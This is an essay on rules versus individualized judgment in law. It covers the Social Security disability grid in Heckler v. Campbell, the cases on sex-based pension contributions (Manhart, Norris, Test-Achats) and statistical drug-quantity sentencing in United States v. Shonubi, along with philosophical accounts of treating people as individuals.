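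Until 1978, a vocational expert would usually testify at each hearing about whether suitable jobs existed. Critics complained that these experts treated similar claimants inconsistently, although they often worked from the same standard guides. The grid replaced their testimony with a lookup that has four inputs:

- Physical ability is the heaviest category of work a person can still do. Sedentary work involves lifting no more than 10 pounds. Light work involves lifting up to 20 pounds at times and up to 10 pounds often.
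- Age falls into three main bands: under 50, 50 to 54, and 55 or over.
- Education runs from illiteracy to high school and beyond.
- Work experience is unskilled or skilled, and skilled workers may or may not have skills they can use in another job.

An official makes a finding on each input, looks for the numbered rule that matches all four, and reads the result. The current version is in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*. For people who can read, did not finish high school and have done only unskilled work, its results are:

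| Heaviest work the person can do | Age 45–49 | Age 50–54 | Age 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Not disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| Light | Not disabled | Not disabled | Disabled |

The judge found that Campbell was 52, had a limited education, had done unskilled work and could still do light work. Under Rule 202.10, that combination made her "not disabled." If she had been three years older, or if the judge had found that she could do only sedentary work, she would have received benefits.

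A federal appeals court ruled for Campbell, saying the agency had to name particular jobs she could do, because otherwise she had no real chance to show that she couldn't do them. The Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices thought the grid was valid, though Thurgood Marshall would have sent the case back because of how the judge ran the hearing.

### What the agency could settle in advance

Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the agency had to answer two questions. The first was what Campbell could still do and what her age, education and experience were, facts about her that the agency had to find from evidence at a hearing. The second was whether jobs existed for a person with those qualifications. That question "is not unique to each claimant," he wrote, so the agency could answer it once, by regulation, for everybody. Two claimants with identical qualifications have the same number of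 jobs open to them in the national economy, so it makes little sense for two experts to give different answers.

That is persuasive about counting jobs, but the agency also relies on a generalization about how age affects adaptability. The grid treats a woman of 54 who can do light work as able to adjust to a new job, and an otherwise identical woman of 55 as unable to, although the number of jobs in the economy is the same for both. In Broz v. Schweiker (1982), another federal appeals court had accepted the rest of the grid but held its treatment of age arbitrary. Powell mentioned the disagreement in a footnote and said that Campbell's case did not raise it.

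An agency that settles a fact once for all claimants can also end up applying outdated information to all of them. The grid assumes about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, 1,600 when light work is included, and 2,500 when medium work is also included, according to the Social Security Administration's staff manual page *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) traces those numbers to publications from the 1960s. In other cases, the agency still uses a directory of occupations that was last revised in 1991, with most entries dating from 1977 or earlier. Until June 2024, the agency treated reptile farmer, one of the directory's occupations, as work that might exist in significant numbers.

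Powell thought claimants had enough protection because the agency had tested its job figures fairly when it made the regulation. But a hotel maid whose back was healthy in 1978 had no reason to comment on a proposed disability regulation, and by the time she needed to dispute the figures, she no longer could.

### When the grid does not apply

The Court gave weight to the limits the regulations place on the grid. A claimant can dispute any of the four findings. If any finding does not match a rule, the rule does not decide the case, and officials must consider all the relevant facts. This happens when a claimant's strength falls between two categories, such as light and medium, or when a condition such as depression, poor eyesight or an intolerance of dust limits her in ways other than strength. Judges also must not apply the age bands "mechanically" to claimants near a boundary.

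When a claimant has both kinds of limitation, officials first check whether her loss of strength alone makes her disabled under the grid. If it does, she receives benefits. If it does not, officials may not deny her claim on that basis and must consider how much her other limitations reduce the work she can do.

Officials often use these exits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's policy is that officials treat the grid as a framework for an individualized decision more often than as the decision itself. When officials refuse a claim in a framework case, they generally cite three occupations that the claimant could still do, which is close to what the appeals court had wanted for Campbell. Marshall pointed out that this would have been little trouble in her case, since an agency that recognizes 1,600 occupations can easily name a few.

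Campbell might have won if the exits had worked for her. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work," without explaining what he meant. Another had reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, which would have put her in the sedentary category and entitled her to benefits. The judge dismissed the second report as "without basis." Campbell had no lawyer, and the judge never told her that the case depended on whether she could do light work, or what light work was. When she said that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, he did not ask how much she could lift. Justice William Brennan observed that the judge could at least have asked how she did her shopping.

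Campbell later applied again, and the agency found her disabled as of January 1, 1981. The second judge had much the same medical evidence but noticed that she was "an obese, sad individual" who had great difficulty sitting, standing and walking. He also took into account her emotional condition, which the first judge had not explored. So the refusal resulted less from the grid than from a poor hearing on the questions that the Court had reserved for hearings.

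### The grid in 2025 and 2026

The agency came close to changing the grid in 2025. ProPublica, citing four officials, reported a plan to update the job listings and remove age almost entirely as a criterion. In most instances, a manual laborer over 50 would then be no more eligible than someone in his twenties. An Urban Institute researcher estimated from an earlier draft that such a change could cut eligibility among new applicants by up to 20 percent, and by up to 30 percent among those aged 50 or over. In November 2025, the head of the agency told an advocate that the plan would not go ahead, according to AARP's *Social Security Drops Planned Changes to Disability Rules*. The Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the plan is not on the agency's list of planned regulations for 2026.

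Some smaller things did change. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that on October 28, 2026, the agency reorganized its staff instructions for claimants who cannot do even the full range of sedentary work. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Cardiovascular Disorder Listings Effective October 30, 2026* (2026) reports that new medical criteria for heart disorders took effect two days later. Those criteria apply at an earlier step, where some conditions are severe enough to qualify a person without the grid, and Campbell would still get the same result from the table today.

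In the dispute over age, advocates for disabled people were defending a generalization. Some workers of 56 could learn a new job easily, but they receive benefits because most people their age could not. As with the ban on executing juveniles, the people the category misdescribes have no reason to complain. The alternative, that age makes no difference, was also a generalization, and it would have hurt the workers for whom age does make a difference.

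### The rise and fall of a ban on presumptions

A decade before *Campbell*, the Supreme Court had seemed ready to outlaw rules of this kind as irrebuttable presumptions, which are conclusions that the law draws from one fact and that nobody may disprove. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the presumption was that unwed fathers were unfit. Peter Stanley had lived on and off for 18 years with the mother of his children, and when she died the state took the children without asking whether he was a good father. Illinois gave married fathers a hearing, even if they had divorced, and the Court held that Stanley was entitled to one too. Justice Byron White conceded that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination," but thought it needlessly endangered the interests of parent and child.

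*Vlandis v. Kline* (1973) involved much less than the loss of a child. Margaret Kline applied to the University of Connecticut from California, then married a Connecticut man and settled with him near the campus. By the time she sued, she had a Connecticut driver's license, car registration and voter registration. But because she had applied from out of state, a new law classed her as a nonresident for as long as she was a student, which cost her an extra $200 for her first semester. Six justices ruled for her. The Court held that a state may not refuse to hear evidence of residence because of a presumption that is "not necessarily or universally true in fact," if the state has a reasonable way to find out the truth.

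In Cleveland Board of Education v. LaFleur (1974), the Court applied the same reasoning to a school board that made pregnant teachers take unpaid leave starting five months before the expected birth. Many teachers can work well beyond that point, and a doctor could say which ones. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, called the preference for individualized determination "nothing less than an attack upon the very notion of lawmaking itself."

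The objection is strong because almost any rule can be restated as an irrebuttable presumption. A minimum driving age of 16 presumes that no 15-year-old can drive safely. That is not universally true, and a state could test each 15-year-old. If the wording of Vlandis sets the test, every law that rests on a generalization is at risk. The test also gives legislators a reason to hide their reasoning. Connecticut lost because it said it was trying to identify residents. If it had simply charged higher tuition to anyone who applied from another state, there would have been no presumption to rebut.

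Rehnquist won a majority a year later in Weinberger v. Salfi (1975). Concetta Salfi married in May 1972. Her husband had seemed healthy, but he had a heart attack within a month and died in November. Social Security paid survivors' benefits only to widows who had been married for at least nine months, a rule meant to exclude people who marry a dying worker for the money. Mrs. Salfi offered to show that her marriage was genuine, but the Court held that the agency did not have to consider her evidence. Rehnquist wrote that applying the earlier cases here would turn them into "a virtual engine of destruction for countless legislative judgments." In his view, Congress could reasonably think that investigating people's motives for marrying would be expensive and unreliable, and that a fixed period would be adequate.

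The Court did not overrule the earlier cases, and lower courts went on citing Vlandis. One relied on the "not universally true" test in a dispute over tuition at the University of Maryland, but the U.S. Supreme Court decided that case on another ground in 1982. Differences in what was at stake and how hard the truth was to find can roughly reconcile the results. Stanley stood to lose his children and LaFleur her income during pregnancy, and a hearing or a doctor could settle the matter. Salfi wanted a statutory benefit, and the agency would have had to judge her reasons for marrying. Kline fits less well because she was arguing over tuition, though her residence was very easy to check.

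Campbell's lawyers had not raised a constitutional claim in the appeals court, so the justices did not ask whether the grid was an irrebuttable presumption. In one respect it is, because a claimant who accepts all four findings may not argue that she, unlike most people with the same findings, could never adapt to another job. But Campbell had a hearing on the facts that led to the result, whereas the only relevant fact Salfi could dispute was the date of the wedding.

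### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, gave the standard economic account of the choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers work out the content of a rule in advance, whereas a standard leaves much of that work to whoever decides each case. A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. It is worth writing when similar cases come up often, because the agency pays for the research once and uses it many times. The grid fits this account well, since officials had repeatedly paid experts to describe the job market before 1978 and afterward looked up the answer in the grid.

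Kaplow also separated timing from detail. Lawmakers can write an extremely detailed rule, and a judge can apply a vague standard by looking at one fact, although people tend to think of rules as crude and standards as subtle. When a rule is crude, the reason is usually the effort it would take to work out in advance how to treat combinations of facts that may never occur.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer described two ways that a rule's crudeness can make it miss its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that its purpose covers. The disability program is meant to support people whose health keeps them from working. The grid is over-inclusive if it gives benefits to a 56-year-old who would happily retrain, and under-inclusive if it refuses them to a 53-year-old who cannot retrain.

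Schauer argues that if officials could depart from the rule whenever this happens, they would no longer have a rule. An official who follows the grid only when she independently agrees that it serves its purpose has to work out what that purpose requires in every case, and so treats the grid as only a suggestion. Having rules at all means accepting some errors. This supports Rehnquist's complaint in LaFleur, but it does not show that a legislature should accept those errors in any particular program.

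Pierre Schlag, another law professor, doubted that general arguments could decide the matter. In *Rules and Standards* (1985), he showed that the arguments come in pairs that cancel out. If one lawyer says that rules are certain, another can reply that standards are flexible, and the claim that rules restrain biased officials meets the reply that standards let decent officials avoid an absurd result. Powell argued both ways. In 1982, in the death penalty case of Eddings v. Oklahoma, he wrote that ignoring individual differences produces false consistency. Sixteen months later, in Campbell, he praised the grid for bringing uniformity to a system that lacked it. Both opinions may be right, but the explanation has to come from what is at stake, how often the question comes up and how good the available rule is, rather than from an abstract preference for fairness or consistency. Officials may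 also turn a standard into something like a rule on their own. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this among bail judges in Texas.

### What an error costs

An invented example shows how an economist might choose. A benefits agency can use a rule that costs $50 a case and gives the wrong answer in 8 percent of cases, or a standard that costs $600 a case and is wrong in 5 percent. Let E be the harm done by an average error, in dollars. The expected cost of each case is then:

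Rule: 50 + 0.08E

Standard: 600 + 0.05E

If an error costs E dollars, the average total cost per case is 600 + 0.05E dollars under the standard and 50 + 0.08E dollars under the rule. The standard is therefore cheaper only if an error costs more than about $18,333. In 1,000 cases, the agency would spend an extra $550,000 to avoid 30 errors.

Whether errors cost that much depends on which losses one counts. A claimant wrongly refused $1,500 a month loses more than $18,333 in 13 months. But the agency keeps that money, so an economist would count her hardship rather than the missed payments, and hardship is difficult to price. The formula also assigns the same value of E to wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, although a wrongful refusal may leave someone without rent. The cost of writing the rule, which Kaplow stresses, hardly matters here. If the research cost $2 million, spreading it over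 2.3 million claims would add less than a dollar to each.

The agency can combine the rule with hearings. Suppose it applies the rule to all claimants and also gives a $600 hearing to the 20 percent whom the rule fits badly. The average cost is $170 a case. If this brings errors down to 6 percent, it is better than the rule alone when an error costs more than $6,000. Giving everybody a hearing would cost another $430 a case and remove one more percentage point of error, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $43,000. This is the main economic argument for a grid that sends some claimants to a hearing, provided that officials can recognize who needs one.

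Now suppose the rule were wrong in only 4 percent of cases. It would be cheaper and more accurate than the hearing, so no value of E could justify the standard. Anyone who still thinks Campbell was owed a hearing is relying on a consideration that the calculation leaves out.

She might be claiming that her loss is hers alone. The sum adds up costs across all claimants, so small savings on thousands of others can offset a serious wrong to her. A right normally blocks that kind of trade, at least up to a point. She might also object to how the mistake came about. An agency that adopts the 8 percent rule knows it will refuse some people who qualify, and has decided not to look for them. An official who listens and gets it wrong has at least tried to find out whether the claimant qualifies. And she may think people facing a serious decision are entitled to give their own account of themselves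 even if it changes nothing, in which case she could object even to a correct refusal.

American courts recognize only part of this. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), also a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court held that how much procedure the Constitution requires depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. These are nearly the same terms as in the formula above. The law professor Jerry Mashaw objected the same year that the test neglects dignity and equality. The Court did not weigh these factors against each other when it struck down an automatic death sentence in Woodson v. North Carolina.

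Still, hearings cost money that could go to other people. At $550 a case, replacing the cheap rule with a hearing for 2.3 million claimants would cost about $1.27 billion. Congress could instead spend that on larger benefits for people who are certainly disabled and also have claims. A right to some chance to be heard, with the length of the hearing depending on cost, is easier to defend than a right to the most accurate hearing possible.

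### Cheap prediction and the microdirective

If rules are crude because detailed ones take too much work to write, reducing that work could change how rules compare with standards. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that computers will do this. A legislature would state a broad aim, such as safe and efficient roads. Software would predict how the aim applies to each situation and send the person a simple command, which they call a microdirective. A driver would see a speed limit set for the road, the weather, and perhaps her own driving record. She would know exactly what to do before she acted, as under a rule, and the command would fit her circumstances as closely as a standard would.

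Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes a similar forecast, using Montana's speed limit as an example. The state once replaced its numerical limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, but its supreme court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. An app that predicted how courts would judge a given speed could have solved that problem. The app would have preserved the standard, whereas Casey and Niblett expect both rules and standards to disappear. In either case drivers would follow a number on a screen, so the practical difference is small.

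Casey and Niblett's software needs a precise aim, and legal standards often don't have one. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines this problem in the American negligence test, which requires people to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. Lawyers disagree about whether that means average care, whatever precautions cost less than the accidents they prevent, or the care required by a community's conventions or by morality. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the test to favor average care, a fringe view among lawyers, because it is comparatively easy to turn into code.

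That would change the law without anyone voting on it. If most drivers on a road go 15 miles an hour over the limit, a machine that used average care as the standard would classify their speed as reasonable, while a jury might find all of them careless. How soon machines can apply a legal standard depends partly on how much we are willing to change the standard to suit them. Sheppard illustrates this with the deliberately absurd example that we could automate every lawsuit tomorrow if we agreed to settle them by spinning a wheel of fortune.

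He accepts that better technology may make the richer readings practical. Even then, he argues, replacing jurors with a machine would close off an old way for citizens to take part in government. This is a real loss to jurors and the public, but the person on trial wants a chance to affect the outcome.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, comes closer to that concern in *Code-Driven Law* (2020). She thinks much of the protection written law gives comes from the room it leaves to argue about what its words mean in a case nobody foresaw. Code fixes the meaning before the case arises, and prediction from past decisions extends their patterns to new cases. Even if a microdirective is updated every second, the driver has nobody to argue with, and may not know why her limit is 48 when the next car's is 55. Such a command would also fail Renée Jorgensen's condition that people know in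 advance which features count against them, unless the software disclosed the reasons along with the limit.

Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to make a benefits rule with more than a million cells (2^20 = 1,048,576). One cell could cover a woman of 52 with a bad back, limited education, halting English and depression, and the result in that cell might well be "disabled." If Campbell's complaint was that the grid ignored relevant facts about her, a longer list of questions would largely meet it. That leaves open whether such a rule would satisfy someone who wanted to be heard.

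But somebody would have to answer the 20 questions correctly. Campbell's first judge got a decisive input wrong because he did not ask her about it, and more inputs would have given him more to get wrong. Even a million cells would not help a person whose problem is missing from the list, and Ohio's death penalty law had the same fault. The actual grid has far fewer cells, but officials must set it aside when a claimant's limitations do not fit, a protection that the bigger table lacks.

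She would also need someone willing to use that power. Campbell had a hearing before a human judge, under a rule that allowed exceptions, but the judge still did not find out how much she could lift.

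## Unequal pension contributions for women: Los Angeles v. Manhart

The women who sued the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power over its pension plan accepted the fact the plan relied on, that women live longer than men on average, whereas Carmen Campbell had disputed a judge's finding about her. The Supreme Court still ruled for the women in City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978).

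According to the opinion on FindLaw, the department employed about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. It promised equal monthly pensions for life to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women would collect their pensions for a few more years on average, their contributions were set 14.84 percent higher than men's. These were deducted from paychecks, so a woman took home less than a man on the same salary. The department dropped the surcharge in 1975, after California outlawed it, but the women sought a refund of their extra contributions.

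### Why a true average was not enough

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of "such individual's" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Justice John Paul Stevens emphasized the word "individual," writing that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone it does not fit. Many of the department's women would die younger than the average man and would get nothing in return for their years of smaller paychecks.

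Some invented figures show how many people a true average can misdescribe. Suppose 100 men and 100 women retire at 65 and die at these ages:

| Age at death | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 28 | 12 |
| 75 | 24 | 16 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 85 | 16 | 24 |
| 90 | 12 | 28 |
| Average | 78 | 82 |

The 100 women live four years longer on average than the 100 men, but 28 of the women die before 78, the men's average age at death, and 28 of the men outlive the average woman. We can pair 76 of the women with men who die at the same age. The whole difference between the averages comes from the other 24 pairs, in which the woman lives 10 to 20 years longer. At these rates, about 560 of the department's 2,000 women would have paid extra for a pension that ended sooner than the average man's.

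Stevens compared the surcharge to refusing a tall woman a job that requires height because women are short on average. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in a separate opinion that the comparison is imperfect, since an employer can measure a woman's height but can't find out when she will die. Chief Justice Warren Burger took this point further in dissent. He argued that, before anyone has died, every woman has the same statistical chance of outliving men, and charging her for that chance treats her "as individually as it is possible to do." On his view, nobody had misjudged the 28 women who happened to die early.

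Burger is right that an average can correctly describe a person's risk even if she then dies young. But the average for women correctly describes a particular woman's risk only if her sex is all that anyone could know about her, and the department had not considered anything else. A woman who smoked heavily had a shorter life expectancy than most women, and the department could have asked her whether she smoked.

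The department also complained that without the surcharge, men would subsidize women. Stevens answered that in any group plan the better risks subsidize the worse, and that "nothing more than habit" makes one subsidy look less fair than another. He cited figures from around 1950 showing that a 20-year-old man could expect to live to about 71 if he was married and about 61 if he was divorced. That gap is wider than the one between the sexes, yet the department did not charge married employees more. It took equal contributions from men and women for its death benefits, although by its own reasoning women were overpaying for those.

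The Court ruled that the unequal contributions were illegal but denied the women a refund, because it feared that backdated awards could ruin pension funds whose managers had reasonably thought the practice legal. Only Justice Thurgood Marshall would have upheld the refund that the lower courts had ordered.

### Norris and the open market

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) extended the ruling from what workers pay in to what they receive. Arizona let its employees put off part of their wages until retirement, then take the money as a lump sum, as fixed payments for a set number of years, or as an annuity, which pays a monthly sum until the buyer dies. The state chose private insurers to sell the annuities, and every insurer used sex to set the payments. One calculated a woman's payment by treating her as a man six years younger. Education Week (1983)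 reported that Nathalie Norris, a state employee, would receive $320 a month, while a man who had saved the same amount would receive $354.

Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same because women, on average, would collect the smaller payments for longer. Marshall replied that this valuation already uses sex to predict how long a woman will live, which was the practice in dispute. Four justices agreed with him. Lewis Powell, who had joined the majority in Manhart, dissented. He wrote that insurers "cannot make individual determinations of life expectancy," so a law about treating workers as individuals had little bearing on them. Marshall pointed out that employers can't always test for a skill either, and that Title VII would still not let them use race instead.

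Neither ruling restricted the insurance business itself. An employer may give retirees equal sums and let them buy annuities on the open market, where sellers may pay women less. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor compared this to paying equal wages in a town whose shops charge women more. Arizona had already stopped offering annuities after losing in the appeals court, so its employees had to buy them on the open market.

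### Test-Achats and the law today

A 2004 European Union directive barred insurers from setting different premiums and benefits for men and women, but it let member states allow differences that accurate statistics supported. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged this exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from December 21, 2012.

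The court reasoned narrowly that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had made a broader argument. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes her objection to using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features." She thought many of the habits that affect how long people live are not specific to one sex.

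The ruling did not favor women in general. Another law firm, CMS, predicted in *Insurance* that women would pay more for car insurance, because they would lose the discount they had received for their sex's better accident record, and that men would receive smaller annuities.

It also left much sorting in place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may still price by age and disability. They may also use sex to calculate reserves, target advertising, and interpret medical facts such as a family history of breast cancer. The Commission also thought that a separate directive still allowed employers' pension schemes to pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it. The American position is almost the reverse, since employers' plans may not use sex but insurers selling to individuals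 often may.

The EU rule still applies, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. In the United States, the law varies by product and state. Since 2014, federal law has barred health insurers from using sex to set premiums for individuals and small employers. California banned the practice for car insurance in 2019. Montana banned it for all insurance in the 1980s but repealed the ban in 2021. Life insurers in most of the country still charge women less than men.

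### The generalization or the trait

Norris's lawyer told the justices that pension payments cannot be based on "aggregates or sex-based annuity tables," Education Week reported. This combines two different objections. The objection to aggregates is that it is wrong to charge a woman for how long other people live, and the objection to sex-based tables is that it is wrong to charge her for being a woman.

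To separate the two objections, suppose the department had charged nonsmokers 14.84 percent more, since they also live longer than average. The objection to generalization would be just as strong, because some nonsmokers die at 66. The objection to the trait would mostly disappear, and Title VII would probably have allowed the charge. American health insurers may not price individual policies by sex, but they may charge a smoker up to one and a half times as much as a nonsmoker. They may also charge a 64-year-old up to three times as much as a young adult, even though many 64-year-olds cost their insurer almost nothing in a given year.

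In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) defend a version of the objection to generalization. We can learn how biased a coin is by tossing that coin many times, but to predict what a person will do we usually need data about other people. They argue that acting on other people's data can count as a wrong, though other considerations may outweigh it. For life insurance to be justified, other considerations would have to outweigh it every time, because insurers can only estimate when a person will die from data about other people's deaths.

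The remedy also suggests that Manhart is about the trait used, which was sex. O'Connor wrote in Norris that employers should use tables that reflect the average longevity of all their workers. With the invented figures above and the department's five men to every woman, such a table would give everyone an expected age at death of about 78.7. For the women as a group, that is a less accurate forecast than 82, because it averages them with the men. If the Court had recognized a claim to be judged on one's own facts, it would be strange for the remedy to take fewer of those facts into account.

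Manhart is best read as a ruling about sex, although Stevens's sentence about true generalizations sounds broader. One reason to single out sex is that employers had long used beliefs about women, some true and some false, to refuse them jobs or pay them less. Stevens thought that sorting workers by sex or race helps to preserve such assumptions. He also pointed out that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. If an accurate average were enough to justify unequal pension contributions, employers could also set them by race. Burger answered that the statutory exception he relied on covered only sex, which may be right as a matter of law but doesn't explain why an accurate average would justify charging women more but not white workers.

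### Two accounts of being treated as an individual

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *We Are All Different* (2011) that a decision-maker treats a person as an individual by using all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available, including statistics. Like Schauer, he holds that other kinds of evidence also rely on generalizations, so he doubts that statistical discrimination as such violates any right. By his test, an official who ignores good statistics and follows a hunch may fail to treat people as individuals.

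Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) starts instead from autonomy, meaning a person's authorship of her own life. He sets two conditions, which Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025) summarizes and adopts. The character condition requires a decision-maker to give weight to how the person has shaped her life through past choices. The agency condition requires any judgment about her future choices to respect her capacity to make them. Someone with violent impulses, for example, may reflect on them and control them. A decision-maker can meet both conditions while using statistics, and without going to unreasonable lengths for evidence.

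Neither account explains Manhart well. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the department should have considered smoking and medical history if it could have asked about them at reasonable cost. But a unisex table would be worse, because it ignores sex as well. Eidelson's character condition also gives the department a reason to ask about smoking, because smoking is at least partly a choice. His agency condition hardly applies, since the department was predicting deaths, not decisions. A department that gave proper weight to a woman's habits and then added a surcharge for her sex could satisfy both philosophers' tests. To condemn the surcharge, they would need a separate objection to sorting people by sex. Lippert-Rasmussen might find one in his wider theory of discrimination, which is based on harm, and Eidelson in his, which is based on disrespect.

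### A model with hundreds of inputs

The two accounts differ on a model that predicts from, say, 300 facts about a person. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a decision based on 300 relevant facts generally treats the person more as an individual than one based on her age and sex. The model falls short, though, if it leaves out something important that was easy to obtain, such as the sister's offer of a room and a job in Nora Pike's case.

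On Eidelson's account, the number of inputs doesn't determine whether a prediction treats Pike as an individual. If most of the 300 are things like her postcode, her parents' income and the schools she attended, they mainly record what happened to her rather than what she did. Ten facts about her own conduct might be better. The early Illinois parole tables do badly on this test, because a prisoner who had reformed could hardly change his score. Whether the agency condition is met also depends on how officials use the output. A parole board ignores Pike's ability to decide otherwise if it treats the 34 percent figure as settling what she will do, but not if it treats the figure as a reason for closer supervision.

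Some risk scores used at sentencing include sex as an input. Removing sex from a model's inputs might not meet the objection to using it, because other inputs can stand in for it. The European Commission allows insurers to use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. Car insurers may therefore charge by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not by the driver's height or weight. A regulator can apply that test to one factor at a time, but the test is much harder to apply to 300 inputs whose effects depend on one another. An input may predict accidents only because it reveals the driver's sex when combined with other inputs.

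### When more information makes a person worse off

Individual assessment can cost a person money. A pension fund that carefully examined a woman who has never smoked, runs every morning and has a 97-year-old mother might charge her far more than 14.84 percent extra. If the fund knew when everyone would die, a woman retiring at 65 would pay for 25 years of pension if she was going to die at 90, and for five if she was going to die at 70. Each woman would pay exactly what her own pension cost, and the fund would no longer provide insurance, because insurance pools people who do not know which of them will need it most.

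Defenders of the claim can reply that it concerns respect, not advantage. James Tyrone Woodson was entitled to have someone consider his evidence before sentencing him, even though a jury could have heard it all and still chosen death. Eidelson's conditions likewise apply whether the price goes up or down.

The reply works against anyone who thinks a bad result refutes the claim, but it is less convincing for pensions. Few people feel disrespected when a pension fund does not ask how much they drink, and many would resent the question. If the claim protects a person's dignity, she should usually be able to waive it, and I suspect most members of a pension fund would. The women in Manhart were asking for equal pay, which did not require the department to know them better.

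### Where the evidence comes from

Sabera uses Eidelson's conditions to argue that courts and police should not act on algorithmic predictions about people, however accurate or fair. She defends negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty and no more than they deserve. Punishing someone more because of a prediction violates this principle, since the person has not yet done what was predicted. Her position is stricter than Jorgensen's, which permits such predictions under certain conditions. Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to study the causes of crime and plan long-term policy. Her argument depends on what people deserve, so it hardly applies to pensions, where nobody thinks a woman deserves to pay more because she is likely to live longer.

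In *Evidence without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) ask why a generalization is true. Their test is whether the evidence would still help predict the outcome in a similar world without the relevant structural injustice, such as housing segregation. Camera footage of a robbery passes, because it would identify the robber there too. A neighborhood's crime record fails if crime is concentrated there because of segregation and neglect. The record of a busy train station passes, because crowds attract pickpockets anywhere. When evidence fails, officials should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens, but they have an added reason to use it to help, for example by improving street lighting.

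The test would probably treat race and sex differently in Manhart. Much of the racial gap in life expectancy in 1973 reflected poverty, segregation and worse medical care, so a surcharge based on race would fail. Women would probably outlive men in a just society too, but perhaps by less. Stevens noted that men smoked more heavily, and that the effects of past job discrimination might also have contributed to the gap. If so, part of the 14.84 percent surcharge would pass the test and part would fail, and nobody knows how to divide it. Courts don't have to make that calculation if using sex is banned, which is a practical reason to prefer a rule about traits, even for people who think the deeper wrong is something else.

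## Estimating a smuggler's heroin from other smugglers: United States v. Shonubi

A ban on using sex to make predictions was enough to settle Manhart, but it would not help Charles Shonubi, who objected to a court judging him by other people's conduct at all. In 1995 a federal judge in Brooklyn set his prison sentence based partly on how much heroin 117 other couriers had swallowed. An appeals court threw out the sentence, although the estimate behind it was very probably right.

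### One seizure and eight trips

On December 10, 1991, Shonubi flew from Lagos to New York via Amsterdam. When a customs inspector at Kennedy Airport asked about his frequent trips to Nigeria, he said he had just been there to get married, and minutes later said he had gone to see his sick mother. He agreed to an X-ray, which showed foreign objects in his gut, and over two days he passed 103 balloons. A chemist picked four of them at random, weighed the heroin mixture inside, and multiplied the average by 103 for a total of 427.4 grams.

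Shonubi turned down a plea deal that might have meant 30 months in prison, according to *United States v. Shonubi* (1993), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. At trial he swore that the balloons had not come from his body and that he had made only four trips. But records from the George Washington Bridge, where he collected tolls, showed absences for eight trips. The job paid $12,000 a year, and he could not explain how he had paid for eight tickets at $900 or more each. The jury convicted him of importing the heroin from the last trip and possessing it with intent to distribute.

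Federal judges at the time set drug sentences with a table that worked much like the disability grid. A judge used the weight of the drugs to find an offense level, then used the level to find a range of months. The weight included "relevant conduct," meaning drugs from related, uncharged crimes, if the prosecution showed that the defendant had more likely than not committed them. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months.

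The Second Circuit agreed that there had been eight smuggling trips but found no proof that Shonubi had carried 427.4 grams on each of the first seven. It said Weinstein's total rested on "surmise and conjecture." To count drugs from the earlier trips, he would need "specific evidence" of their weight, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. The court also told him to raise Shonubi's offense level by two for lying under oath.

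### The 117 couriers

For the new sentencing, the prosecution's statistician, David Boyum, obtained customs data on 117 Nigerians caught at Kennedy Airport with swallowed heroin between Shonubi's first and last trips. Their loads ranged from 42 to 1,225 grams and averaged 432.1, very close to Shonubi's. Boyum had a computer pick seven loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. In 99 percent of the runs, the total was more than 2,090.2 grams. The prosecutors concluded that there was a 99 percent chance Shonubi had carried at least that much on his first seven trips.

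Weinstein set out the experts' objections at length in the District Court's *United States v. Shonubi* (1995). Michael Finkelstein, the defense expert, pointed out that the data showed how couriers differed from one another, but not how one courier's loads changed from trip to trip. A beginner might carry less. People with heavier loads might also be caught more often, which would make the average too high. He added that the December trip, unlike the four balloons the chemist chose, was not selected at random. Shonubi's travel history had helped get him stopped, so that trip might not be typical of his earlier ones.

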